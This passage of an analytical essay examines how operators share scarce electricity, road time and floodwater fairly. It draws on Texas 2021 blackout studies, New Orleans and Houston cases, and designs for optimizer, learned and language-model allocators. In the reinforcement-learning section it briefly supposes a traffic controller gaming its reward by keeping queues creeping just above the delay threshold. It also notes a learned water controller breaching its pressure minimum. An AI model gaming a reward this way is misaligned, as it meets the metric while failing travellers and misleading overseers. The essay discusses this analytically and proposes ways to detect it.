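
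Towns have therefore tried to keep the traffic out. Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to nonresidents at rush hour in January 2018 and threatened drivers with $200 fines. A state court struck down the restrictions that August because the borough hadn't gotten state approval. Closures can also hurt neighboring towns by pushing the traffic onto their streets.

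### Who actually got paid

The clearest payments went to people with a contract or a meter reading that established how much they were owed. British wind farms are paid almost automatically when the operator reduces their output. Swedish households were paid because the operator had already collected the congestion rent and knew how much electricity each had used. The Bronx had neither a contract nor a meter reading to set the amount, so its compensation came as public projects whose size officials had to negotiate.

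In Britain, lack of money was probably not the main obstacle to compensation, since even LCP Delta's estimate of the rent would have covered most of the losses. But generators, southern households and consumers in general had all been led to expect a share of the rent, and the government never published how it would divide the money. The government also had no good way to compensate the people who would pay for investors' caution, because that caution would have raised strike prices years before the first rent came in.

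Who gets compensated depends heavily on when the revenue is assigned. New York's legislature assigned it before the first driver paid, which protected transit riders' share and left everyone else to bargain over the remainder. If Riverside's residents agree to the total-benefit rule in return for a promise of later payment, they will have to compete for the $80,000 with everyone else who has lost something. They would be much safer with a right to 48 MWh that the operator could take only by buying it from them.

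## Who bears shortages and floods, and whether vulnerability weights help

Riverside benefits most from a guaranteed 48 MWh if it would otherwise lose out repeatedly. Supporters of priority for the worst-off usually assume that poor and minority neighborhoods lose more service, and that an operator can measure need well enough to correct for it. The February 2021 winter storm in Texas has become the main test of the first assumption. It left more than four million homes and businesses without electricity, and more than 200 people died.

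### Why Texas couldn't rotate its blackouts

Cold weather shut down power plants and reduced the supply of natural gas that many of them burn. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), ERCOT first ordered 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on February 15. By 7 p.m. it needed 20,000 MW of cuts, about 28% of its record winter demand. The cuts lasted nearly three days. ERCOT decided how much power to cut, and local utilities chose which circuits to switch off.

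Utilities normally rotate blackouts so that nobody goes without power for long. In Texas, they were supposed to spare circuits that served critical customers such as hospitals, as well as circuits reserved for automatic disconnection, the last defense if the grid's frequency collapses. The reserved circuits carried at least a quarter of the load.

Suppose a utility has twenty equal feeders and has to keep six switched off. If all twenty take turns, each is off for about seven hours a day. If eight serve critical customers and stay on, the other twelve are each off half the time. If the utility also holds five in reserve, only seven are left to share the six outages, and each is off for more than 20 hours a day. FERC found that Texas utilities did use some of the reserved circuits, which weakened the last defense, and still had trouble rotating outages.

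The list of critical customers also left out most of the natural gas facilities that FERC surveyed, so the blackouts cut power to some of the wells and processing plants that supplied the power stations. This made the gas shortage worse, although much of it had begun before the blackouts started.

### Hospitals and their neighbors

When a utility spares a hospital's circuit from a blackout, it also spares everyone else on it, often hundreds of neighbors. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, quote an energy consultant, Alison Silverstein, who says these neighbors are "essentially freeloading". She says the circuits without critical customers, which utilities cut first, tend to serve more low-income residents.

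Skibell and Lee obtained figures by ZIP code from Austin's city-owned utility for the morning of February 16, the peak of the crisis. Downtown, 8% of customers had no power. In two neighboring ZIP codes in East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, 62% to 77% had none. But in some wealthy suburbs 89% or more of customers lost power, and across the whole service area the share of customers cut off had no statistically significant relationship with income. Hospitals don't fully explain the pattern either, since more than half of customers lost power in some ZIP codes with a hospital.

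Local leaders trace East Austin's shortage of critical facilities to segregation. In 1928, the city adopted a plan that created a "Negro District" east of downtown. A rule to protect hospitals can reproduce the effects of that plan, even though the rule doesn't mention race.

Smaller circuits would let a utility protect the hospital without protecting everyone around it. Smart meters could do the same house by house, but Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher in Austin, said the system behind them could handle only a couple of thousand switching requests a day.

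### Where the Texas studies disagree

Utilities in San Antonio and Houston declined to give Skibell and Lee neighborhood figures, so most researchers had to infer who lost power. In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah (2023) used nighttime satellite images to compare each spot's brightness during the storm with its brightness over the previous 13 months, after correcting for clouds and snow. If a spot was much darker than usual, Shah assumed that everyone there had lost power.

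*Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) draws on telephone interviews with households in eight metropolitan areas five months after the storm. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) and *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues, 2022) use mobile phone activity in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, on the assumption that activity drops when the power fails.

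| Study | Evidence | Race and ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Night lights across Texas | 33% of people without power in the areas with the largest minority share, 18–19% in mostly white areas | Higher odds of an outage in richer areas |
| Grineski and colleagues | Survey of 753 households | 58.6 hours without power for Black householders, 34.8 for white ones | No significant difference |
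| Lee and colleagues | Phone activity in Harris County | Longer, more widespread outages in minority areas | Longer, more widespread outages in poor areas |
| Coleman and colleagues | Phone activity in Harris County | No significant difference | None overall, but about three days longer in the poorest of the hardest-hit areas |
| Skibell and Lee | Austin utility records for one morning | Not tested across the city | No significant relationship |

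The evidence for a racial gap is fairly strong because the satellite images and the survey have different weaknesses, yet both show one. People may misremember an outage after five months, but this would create a 24-hour gap only if Black and white householders misremembered differently. The survey figures also adjust for income, renting and the severity of the cold. The survey found no significant difference for Hispanic householders.

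The size of the gap is less certain. Grineski and colleagues cite an earlier satellite report, co-written by Shah, that put the share without power at about half in areas with many minority residents and a tenth in mostly white areas. In the 2023 paper, the share in areas with many minority residents is less than twice the share in mostly white areas. Shah's satellite estimates closely matched the utility's figures for Austin but missed about a quarter of the places in Houston where sensors had detected an outage.

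The results on income are inconsistent. In Shah's raw figures, between 22% and 24% of people lost power at every income level. After adjusting for race, county and other factors, the odds of an outage rose by 7.8% for each additional $10,000 of median income. The areas most likely to lose power were well-off ones with many minority residents, so an operator that gave extra weight to low incomes would not have helped them.

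The phone data look like the weakest evidence. Phone activity also drops when people leave for a hotel or a relative's house, which is easier for those with money. Coleman and colleagues recorded no lasting disruption in about half of Harris County's census tracts, the small areas the US census uses. Yet in a survey by the University of Houston (2021), 91% of the county's residents said they had lost power, for an average of 49 hours. The two phone studies use the same type of data and share an author, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

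### Old wires and new decisions

Even a well-measured gap doesn't show that an operator treated anyone unfairly. Suppose Hillside and Riverside have ten feeders each, and six of Hillside's are protected because they serve critical customers. The operator draws lots among the fourteen unprotected feeders and switches off seven. On average, Riverside loses five feeders and Hillside loses two. Each neighborhood loses half of its unprotected feeders, so the gap comes from where the critical customers are. If the operator had switched off seven feeders in Riverside and none in Hillside, its choice of feeders would have added to the gap.

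To make this comparison, an outsider needs to know which circuits the utility could have cut and which it did cut. Without those records, the Texas studies can only rule out some explanations. Shah found that having a police station, fire station, hospital or water plant lowered an area's odds of an outage by about 16%, too little to explain the racial gap. The link between outages and minority population was much weaker when Shah compared areas within the same county, so much of the statewide gap came from differences between counties. Those differences could reflect where power plants and high-voltage lines failed, how well companies had maintained local networks, or how much ERCOT asked each utility to cut.

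Coleman and colleagues also compared the Texas blackouts with damage from Hurricane Ida in Louisiana later that year. They conclude that deliberate cuts may be more unequal than storm damage. One of their measures put inequality at 0.64 in Texas, 0.62 in inland Louisiana and 0.52 on the coast. But on their other measure, the Texas outages were less unequal than those in inland Louisiana, at 0.42 compared with 0.52. They also had utility records for Louisiana but only phone activity for Texas. I wouldn't conclude from this that outages are shared less fairly when operators impose them than when hurricanes cause them.

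Everyday outages are better evidence about old networks, because most start with a fault that nobody chose. *Electricity inaccessibility across historically redlined and present-day disadvantaged areas* compares outages in New York City from 2017 to 2019 with federal maps from the 1930s that graded neighborhoods for mortgage lending. The areas with the best grade still had fewer outages some eighty years later. *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) cites another New York study, in which outages during rain lasted 12.4 hours on average in the most vulnerable neighborhoods and 7.7 in the least vulnerable. The length of an outage also depends on where the utility sends repair crews first, so the operator's decisions may explain part of that difference.

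Some outages that seem to result from bad wiring result from decisions that somebody could still change. FERC's final report on the Texas storm recommends improving utilities' ability to rotate blackouts. *Fair Blackout Rotation for Distribution Systems under Extreme Weather Events* (Sun, Kitamura and Nikovski, 2022) proposes software for this. The software divides each feeder into sections wherever there is a switch and records how long each section has already been off. It then looks for a schedule that limits the longest outage and the difference between any two sections, while keeping the total energy lost low. But the schedule can only separate homes that have a switch between them, so a neighborhood with few switches would still lose power all at once.

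### The New Orleans blackout of May 2025

About 100,000 customers in and around New Orleans lost power on the hot Sunday of Memorial Day weekend in 2025. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reports that MISO, which oversees the grid across 15 states, ordered two utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to cut specific amounts of power within 30 minutes.

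There was enough electricity elsewhere, but the lines couldn't carry it to the city. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* explains that a tornado in March had disabled a major line and that eight generating units were unexpectedly out of service. To reduce the load on the remaining lines, MISO had to cut power in the area they supplied, regardless of who lived there. A vulnerability weight could at most have changed which feeders in that area were shut off.

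Entergy, MISO and the staff of the state regulator each investigated. *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), a summary of their findings by the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, reports that half of local generation was unavailable. Some of those plants were down for planned work, so earlier scheduling partly caused the shortage. The companies had also known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain but hadn't warned the public. That was a separate failure, because a warning would have helped people who needed to charge medical equipment or find somewhere cool, even if the cuts were unavoidable. In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, Entergy concedes that it didn't carry out the order satisfactorily.

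An earlier blackout in the city is a clearer example of an operator's mistake. On a very cold night in February 2021, Entergy New Orleans had to shed only 26 MW, but it cut off more than three times as many customers as necessary, according to the New Orleans City Council. The network did not require the extra cuts, and the council ordered an investigation.

In Brooklyn, one company made the whole decision, so residents knew whom to blame. Gothamist's *Con Ed Intentionally Cut Power To Swaths Of Brooklyn Amid Heat Wave* (2019) describes how Con Edison cut power to several southeastern neighborhoods on a hot Sunday evening in July 2019. T&D World's *Con Edison Faces US$25 Million in Penalties for 2019 Manhattan, Brooklyn Outages* (2020) reports that state regulators threatened the company with $25 million in penalties after a 13-month inquiry into this outage and a Manhattan blackout the same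 month.

### Holding or releasing floodwater in Houston

An operator may also have to decide who gets an excess of something, such as floodwater. The US Army Corps of Engineers built the Addicks and Barker dams west of Houston in the 1940s to protect the city from floods along Buffalo Bayou. The reservoirs behind them are normally dry. Under the Corps' 2012 operating manual, staff close the gates when heavy rain threatens the area downstream. Once the danger has passed, they release the water slowly enough for the bayou to carry it without flooding homes. But if a reservoir passes a set level and keeps rising, they must open the gates on a fixed schedule to protect the dam, even if this floods people downstream.

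Hurricane Harvey triggered both parts of the rule in August 2017. While the gates were closed, water backed up past government-owned land into upstream neighborhoods. Shortly after midnight on August 28, the Corps began releasing water, and the bayou flooded homes downstream as well. Upstream owners had reason to want the gates opened sooner, and downstream owners to want them kept closed longer. If either dam had failed, the flood would have been far worse.

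Upstream and downstream owners sued for compensation, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property for public use. In December 2019, a judge of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled for the upstream owners. The Corps had known for decades that a big enough storm would push the water past the land it had bought. In February 2020, another judge of the same court dismissed the downstream case, ruling that Texas law gave owners no right to perfect flood protection. An appeals court reversed that decision in June 2022 and sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the releases amounted to a taking and whether the emergency excused them. In October 2022, the judge in the upstream case set compensation for six test properties, and both the owners and the government appealed.

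More than five years after the storm, upstream owners had won a ruling that the government owed them money, while downstream owners had won only the right to continue their lawsuit. The gates' schedule depends on the water level and how fast it is rising, not on how many people live on each side or how poor they are. Adding vulnerability weights during the storm would have been dangerous if it had delayed a release needed to protect the dam. The larger choice came when the government bought too little land for the reservoirs it was building, and homes were later built on the land it hadn't bought.

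### When everyone gets the same hours of water

The Texas storm also burst pipes and left many homes without running water. In Grineski and colleagues' survey, Black householders went without it for 57.0 hours and white householders for 31.6, after the same adjustments. Nobody planned those outages, so the figures reflect buildings and pipes more than any rule for sharing water.

Planned rationing can be unequal too, even when everyone has the same timetable. Suppose a utility opens the main valve for three hours a day, and the empty pipe takes an hour to fill as far as Riverside. Hillside gets three hours of water and Riverside gets two, probably at lower pressure because Hillside's residents are filling their tanks. These effects may contribute to the shorter hours and lower pressure that poor neighborhoods often get under intermittent supply. Households also differ in storage, since a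 large tank can hold enough water for the whole day and a few buckets can't. Measuring a service floor at the tap instead of the valve would account for the delay in filling the pipe, but not for this difference in storage.

### Vulnerability indexes on a model of the Texas grid

If some places do lose more, a planner has to identify them. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, tested whether standard vulnerability indexes identify them well enough. In dry, windy weather, utilities sometimes switch off power lines that could start a fire, which can leave whole communities without electricity. Burying a line removes the risk but costs $5 million to $10 million a mile, so a utility has to choose which lines to bury.

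Pollack and colleagues simulated five high-risk days in July 2021 on an artificial grid with 6,717 connection points that resembles the real Texas network, using actual data on fire risk and population. The baseline plan spent $1 billion to minimize the total electricity lost.

They then added a requirement from Justice40, a US federal policy that ran from 2021 to January 2025 and promised 40% of the benefits of certain investments to disadvantaged communities. The model had to direct either 40% of the budget or 40% of the reduction in outages to vulnerable census tracts. They identified those tracts using the policy's own index, a version of it adapted to wildfires in Texas, or the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI).

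In another set of plans, the model minimized the largest percentage loss suffered by any population group rather than the total loss. This is maximin applied to groups of people instead of places. The table shows the percentage of each group's electricity demand that went unserved under some of the plans.

| Plan | Everyone | Indigenous | Low-income | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total loss | 0.33% | 0.97% | 0.33% | 0.07% |
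| 40% of budget to Justice40 tracts | 0.35% | 1.07% | 0.34% | 0.06% |
| 40% of budget to SVI tracts | 0.37% | 1.18% | 0.34% | 0.07% |
| 40% of outage reduction to Justice40 tracts | 0.45% | 1.41% | 0.40% | 0.07% |
| 40% of outage reduction to SVI tracts | 0.37% | 0.88% | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| Maximin across groups | 0.55% | 0.75% | 0.46% | 0.08% |
| Maximin, plus 40% of outage reduction to Justice40 tracts | 0.72% | 0.79% | 0.62% | 0.70% |

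The baseline plan left Indigenous residents with almost three times the average loss. Every index-based plan except one increased their loss, and the exception reduced it only slightly. Even the adapted index, which counted only fire risk within Texas, raised their loss to 1.09% or 1.29%, depending on the requirement.

One reason is that an index describes the average resident of a tract. Suppose 40 of a tract's 4,000 residents are Indigenous and half of them are poor. Those 20 people add only half a percentage point to the tract's poverty rate, so they barely change the index. The indexes also did not predict well where the power would fail. The SVI classed 38% of all Texas tracts as vulnerable, but only 28% of the tracts that lost power. Some tracts that none of the indexes flagged were in the top 1% of the state for fire risk.

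The other reason is that spending money on a place doesn't always prevent outages there. The requirements probably shifted money toward sparsely populated tracts or expensive lines, where each dollar prevented fewer outages. At a budget of $750 million, requiring 40% of the outage reduction to go to Justice40 tracts more than doubled the spending per Indigenous resident, yet their outages increased.

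Maximin reduced the loss for Indigenous residents, who make up less than 1% of the state's population, to 0.75%, but it left everyone else worse off. The total loss rose by two-thirds, and low-income residents as a group lost more power than under the baseline. Still, the higher total is only about half a percent of demand, so a supporter can reasonably call it a small sacrifice.

Pollack and colleagues rate the last plan in the table best because every group loses less than 1% and the groups' losses are close together. But every group they report on loses more power under that plan than under maximin alone, and the loss for Black residents rises almost ninefold. The solver stopped within 5% of the best solution, which could explain some of the smaller differences but not the increase for Black residents. The last plan is therefore an example of leveling down, and an operator that judged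 plans by the gap between groups would choose it.

These results come from one artificial grid, and Pollack and colleagues warn that they may not apply to places such as California. The results also concern where to spend money in advance. An operator that uses an index as a weight during a shortage would face the same problem with averages, but not the cost of burying lines. Protecting groups directly avoids the averaging but requires a list of groups. The list in this study covered race, income and health insurance, so a plan could meet its target and still leave people who depend on ventilators without power the longest.

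## How a chosen rule is written into a controller

A council that has settled on a rule still has to hand it to engineers, and no program can maximize "share shortages fairly and protect people at medical risk". Hall and colleagues propose four steps for turning such a mandate into the controller's objective:

1. List the outcomes the network allows, and write down what each one costs each person or place.
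2. Decide which of those costs the operator can compare between people, since this determines which formulas are available.
3. Set the remaining numbers, such as weights, a benchmark or a penalty for inequality, and give a reason for each.
4. Compute the best outcome, and publish the formula, its numbers and the comparison assumed in step 2.

For solar panels, the published reason for counting every kilowatt of lost output equally might be that all the households have identical panels and pay the same tariff. A household on a different tariff would then know which assumption to dispute.

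Researchers rarely publish such statements. De Winkel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on algorithms that ask customers to reduce their use or output when a local grid is full. Most of the value judgments were made in the equations or simulation settings, with little discussion. Even when engineers named an injustice they wanted to address, the reviewers found no link between it and the principles, data or metrics they chose. One paper argued that its results "may be judged socially acceptable" because the Gini index peaked at 0.45, about the level of inequality in the United States. The reviewers want policymakers to decide who and what count, over what area and for how long, and engineers to check that the design follows those decisions.

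### Who counts and what the controller measures

Suppose 10,000 people live in each neighborhood and the operator uses Nash's rule, which gives Hillside 60 MWh and Riverside 40. Another 5,000 people from other towns work in Hillside in the evening. If the operator counts them and weights each neighborhood by the number of people there, Hillside gets three-fifths of the line, or 72 MWh, and Riverside gets 32. If it instead treats Hillside's firms as a third claimant with the same weight as each neighborhood, each claimant gets a third of the line, and Riverside gets 26.7 MWh.

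Most of the algorithms in the review define the parties by their equipment, such as solar panels or electric cars. An algorithm can then treat all solar owners alike without anyone checking how households without panels fare. *Fairly Wired* points out that most load-shedding methods make decisions for a whole connection point on the grid, which is often unfair to the individual households behind it.

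The next choice is whether to measure the cut or the electricity that remains. De Winkel and colleagues give the example of an operator that has to cut 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from two households that normally use 50 and 100. Dividing the cut equally leaves them with 40 and 90, while dividing the remaining electricity equally gives each 65. The first household uses only 50, so in practice the second would bear the whole cut.

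A junction controller can count vehicles or people. Suppose a bus carrying 30 passengers is waiting on a side street, and 12 cars carrying 15 people are waiting on the main road. The controller will favor the main road if it counts vehicles and the side street if it counts people. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of signal controllers that learn by trial and error, and only two of the studies included pedestrians in the score used to train the controller.

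### The period and the reference point

The period over which gains are compared also matters in the earlier spare-bus simulation by Hall and colleagues. The operator had up to four spares a day to add to the city's six buses and the suburb's three. It measured the total waiting time that the spares saved in each zone and favored whichever zone gained less. When it had to equalize the gains every day, it sent more spares to the suburb on days when the city was busy, because each spare in the city was already helping more people. When it compared the expected totals for the week instead, it sent more spares to the city on busy days and made up for it in the suburb on moderate days. Both zones saved more waiting time over the week under the weekly comparison.

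Only 11 of the 52 papers in the review considered burdens over time. Doing so raises questions such as whether a household that uses nothing during a holiday earns credit for later.

Changing the reference point can reverse which neighborhood gets more. Suppose the operator keeps Nash's rule but changes the reference point from no service to the essential needs given earlier, 10 MWh in Hillside and 30 in Riverside. Meeting those needs takes 55 of the line's 120 units, and the rule divides the other 65 equally. Hillside then gets 42.5 MWh and Riverside gets 51.7.

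A well-chosen reference point can also reduce what the operator has to know. The operator can't see how much a household values the solar power it uses at home, but once the household is exporting, each extra kilowatt-hour is worth the money it earns. Hall and colleagues show that if the reference point is zero exports, an operator using Nash's rule needs to measure only how much each household exports.

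### The formula and the absolute limits

The choice between the sum, Nash's rule and maximin matters as much on other networks as on the example's line. Hall and colleagues simulated a transmitter that divides its power among three people watching video. Maximizing the sum gave the power to the viewers who could use it most efficiently and left the others with too little. Nash's rule gave everyone equal power, and maximin divided the power to equalize picture quality, however much the viewer with the worst reception needed.

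Even a familiar rule's name can leave its formula unspecified. In the review, 38 papers divided burdens or benefits "proportionally", but together they used 18 different factors to set the proportions, including current solar output, the number of past requests and how reliably a customer had responded to them.

Finally, somebody has to decide what the controller may never trade away. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) simulates a day of load shedding for two groups, one of which has medical or accessibility needs. When the operator only minimized a weighted objective, it cut 76.5 MWh, including 49.7 MWh from the group with those needs. Adding a cap on the disparity between the groups and a minimum level of service reduced that group's loss to 14.2 MWh without changing the total. The data are artificial and the original weights already disadvantaged that group,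 so the size of the improvement means little. But in the simulation, the limits did protect the group from badly chosen weights.

Traffic signals may need a maximum wait, for safety as well as fairness. Riehl and colleagues note that drivers often see very long waits as unfair and respond by running the red light, which causes accidents.

### An optimizer with an explicit objective

The easiest implementation to inspect is an optimizer whose objective and constraints are written out. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, use this objective:

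minimize (cost of generation) + λ × (total megawatts cut)

In their main test λ is 10,000, so avoiding cuts matters far more than saving fuel. Besides the physical limits of the grid, they add four about fairness:

- No place loses more than 40% of its demand.
- No place's percentage cut exceeds a set multiple of the average.
- The percentage cuts at any two places differ by no more than a set amount.
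- For each of five community characteristics, such as disability or minority status, the operator multiplies each place's cut by its score and adds up the results. The sum must stay below a threshold.

Zhou and colleagues intend the last limit to make the cuts independent of those characteristics. However, neither the cuts nor the scores can be negative, so the operator can lower the sum only by cutting less, especially where scores are high. A tight threshold therefore gives priority to vulnerable places, which a regulator might want but which isn't neutral.

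Another problem is that plans can tie. In the small example that Zhou and colleagues use to explain their method, demand at three places is 20, 30 and 40 MW, and the power plants can supply only 80 of the 90 MW. Cuts of 10%, 10% and 12.5% satisfy every limit, but so do cuts of 5%, 10% and 15%. Both remove 10 MW and get the same score, so how much power each place loses depends on which solution the software finds. The specification needs a tie-breaker, such as choosing the plan with the smallest maximum percentage cut.

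A plan that is fair when the optimizer makes it can also produce an unfair result once the controller has carried it out. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries and reduced the capacity of one line for six hours. The initial maximin plan spread the extra cost over every household. But the controller kept replanning, and by the end the household with the largest load behind that line had borne even more than under the total-benefit rule. The community's total cost was also higher than under the total-benefit rule, by 13% with maximin and 4% with Nash's rule.

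### A controller trained on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to a higher score, called the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained one to run three intersections on Elgin Street in Melbourne. Its reward is:

−(people in vehicles moving slower than 5 km/h + pedestrians waiting to cross)

In Zhang and colleagues' traffic-light controller, everyone counts equally, whether in a car, on a bus or on foot. For the next two phases of the lights, the controller chooses how to divide the green time at each of three intersections and how long the two phases last in total. There are 49 possible divisions at each intersection and 41 possible durations, which makes about 4.8 million combinations. The program scores each division and each duration separately, so it needs only 188 scores.

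The researchers ran seven traffic scenarios, including rush hour and school opening times, 20 times each. They report that the controller reduced the number of delayed travelers more than nine alternatives did, including fixed timings.

A learning program could exploit the reward. A car moving at 6 km/h doesn't count as delayed, so the program could improve its score by keeping a queue creeping forward, even if nobody arrived any sooner. Measuring travel times separately would expose this.

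Like the water controller's average pressure gap, the reward treats one long wait the same as many short ones with the same total. The program receives the number of pedestrians at a crossing but not how long they have been there, so it can't favor whoever has waited longest. Zhang and colleagues call their goal equity, but in practice it is the total-benefit rule with a better count of the people affected. Hall and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, which doesn't work for fairness judged on each party's total. One solution is to give the program a running record like the one described earlier for turn-taking.

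The program also has little reason to learn to serve quiet places well, because a crossing with one pedestrian every ten minutes has almost no effect on the score. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) uses two measures that can reveal this neglect: the longest period during which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds, and the wait that only 1% of vehicles exceed.

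### A fast model that imitates the optimizer

Load shedding sometimes has to happen within seconds or even milliseconds. On a test network with 73 connection points, modeled on the area between Los Angeles and Las Vegas, the optimizer took a median of 6.13 seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which limits are binding, meaning the best solution reaches them exactly. Finding that solution then only requires solving a set of linear equations, which took 0.0003 seconds.

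The training data came from running the optimizer on 2,500 combinations of demand at two of the 73 points. Only seven patterns of binding limits appeared, and only six limits were binding in some cases but not others. The network predicted whether each of these six would bind with 99.46% accuracy. If that figure is the share of individual predictions that were right, then with six predictions per shortage, up to 3.2% of shortages could involve at least one mistake.

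When every prediction is right, the solution is exactly the optimizer's, but a wrong prediction can hurt a single location. Suppose the operator maximizes total megawatt-hours but guarantees Riverside 32 MWh. The guarantee is binding only when Hillside's demand exceeds 72 MWh. If Hillside's demand is 80 MWh and the network wrongly predicts that the guarantee won't be binding, the equations give Hillside all 80 MWh and Riverside 26.7. Riverside gets 5.3 MWh less than its guarantee, while Hillside gets 8 MWh more than it would have with a correct prediction.

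Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to patterns that were rare in the training data, and suggest collecting more samples. But a shortage caused by rising demand at one of the other 71 points could produce patterns the network was never trained on. A safer design would check every proposed solution against all the limits before acting on it, which takes very little time, and use a stored emergency plan if the solution failed.

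Average accuracy can be misleading for other learned allocators too. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) trains a neural network to divide indivisible items. Its allocations averaged about 97% of the best possible score under Nash's rule. Its worst case was about 92%, whereas one established fair-division procedure fell as low as 39%. This is good evidence that learned models can beat simple procedures, but the score measures the group as a whole, and a small drop in it can still mean a large loss for one member.

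### Language models asked to divide scarce resources

An operator could also describe the shortage to a language model and ask it what to do. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of such models as allocators. In it, 20 models assigned questions and math problems to 12 smaller models, with each task treated as a chance to work. The combined score multiplies equality by efficiency. Equality is one minus the Gini index of the tasks received, and efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost.

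| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Simple rule: whoever has performed best | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best language model | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (high), the worst language model | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models strongly favor totals over equality. I think that gives the models too much credit. All 20 divided the tasks less equally than random assignment, but none reached 60% of the efficiency of the simple rule that favors the best performers, partly because several leading models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance.

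Small changes to the prompt shifted the allocation. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Promising a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised the equality score by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Describing fairness as a value in itself raised the equality score by only 0.02. A utility that asked for shorter answers to save time could therefore unintentionally change who gets power.

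A language model's choice of allocation can also depend on how the question is posed. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four older models to divide items among people and compared their answers with human ones. People often chose the most equal outcome, but the models rarely did. Yet when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list of allocations, they consistently preferred the equal one. This might support having an optimizer produce the options and a language model choose among them, though the order of the options could affect the choice. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) finds that a standard test of how models weigh their own gains against other people's is sensitive to option order.

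Newer models don't necessarily match people's fairness judgments better than older ones. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable and compared the answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the people 61% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 agreed 67% of the time. Training two models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common response. Because the questions concern a model's own share, the results are more relevant to using models as stand-ins for residents than as operators.

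In a test closer to infrastructure, *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) has a language model set policy for a simulated local electricity market. The model's policies lowered the Gini index of households' energy burden by 0.046 compared with no policy. The evidence that they reduced inequality more than a simple written rule was only suggestive, and a written rule has the advantage that residents can read it.

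### A specification for Hillside and Riverside

A council might adopt the specification below. It assumes a five-hour evening shortage and uses the earlier figures for essential needs.

| Item | Decision | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Every resident of either neighborhood, once each. Firms and commuters have no separate claim. | Council |
| What the operator measures | Megawatt-hours delivered, according to customers' meters | Council |
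| Essential needs | 10 MWh an evening in Hillside and 30 in Riverside | Council, with medical advice |
| Comparisons | The operator compares essential needs and makes no assumption about whose further use is worth more. | Council |
| Period | Essential needs apply every hour, and the rest over 28 days. | Council |
| Formula | Maximize (h − 10) × (r − 30) | Engineers, with council approval |
| Absolute limits | h + 1.5r ≤ 120. Neither neighborhood gets more than it wants. Hillside gets at least 2 MWh every hour and Riverside at least 6. | Engineers for the line, council for the minimums |
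| If the line can't meet essential needs | Reduce both minimums by the same percentage. | Council |
| Catching up | If a neighborhood gets less than planned, add the difference to its next allocation once both minimums are met. Unused power earns no credit, and debts expire after 28 days. | Council |
| Software | An optimizer makes the decision. The operator may use a faster model's answer only if it meets every limit. A language model may forecast demand but can't change this page. | Engineers |
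| Changes | Only by public vote, after the council publishes the old and new allocations | Council |

Engineers also need cases with known answers, so that they can test the software before using it.

| Situation | Hillside (MWh) | Riverside (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Both want 80 MWh | 42.5 | 51.7 |
| Hillside wants only 30 MWh | 30 | 60 |
| A fault leaves 55 units of line capacity | 10 | 30 |
| A fault leaves 44 units | 8 | 24 |

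On a normal evening, this rule delivers 94.2 MWh in total, about 12% less than the maximum. Riverside's essential need is the figure most worth disputing. If the council set it at 20 MWh instead of 30, Hillside would get 7.5 MWh more every evening and Riverside 5 MWh less.

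## How to check which values a controller follows

A council can publish a specification like the one for Hillside and Riverside, but a Riverside resident may still wonder a year later whether the operator follows it. An auditor can read the specification, compare what each neighborhood received, or rerun past shortages under a different rule. The auditor can also infer the operator's implied weights from its decisions. These weights are the relative importance of each location that would explain those decisions.

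### Reading the specification

The quickest check is to read the formula, its numbers and its limits. If the council voted for (h − 10) × (r − 30) and the software's settings contain (h − 10) × (r − 20), an auditor can find the mistake without waiting for a shortage.

But even a correct formula can give the wrong allocation if its inputs are wrong. Suppose a separate program forecasts that Riverside will want only 40 MWh this evening, when it will want 80. The specification doesn't allow either neighborhood more than it wants, so the operator sends Riverside 40 MWh and Hillside 60. With a correct forecast, Riverside would have received 51.7 MWh, so it lost 11.7 MWh even though the operator followed the specification.

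Reading the reward is also a weak check on a controller that learned by trial and error, because the controller may not have learned to do what the designers meant to encourage. The water controller described earlier, for example, sometimes let pressure fall below the minimum even though its training penalized this.

### Comparing what each neighborhood received

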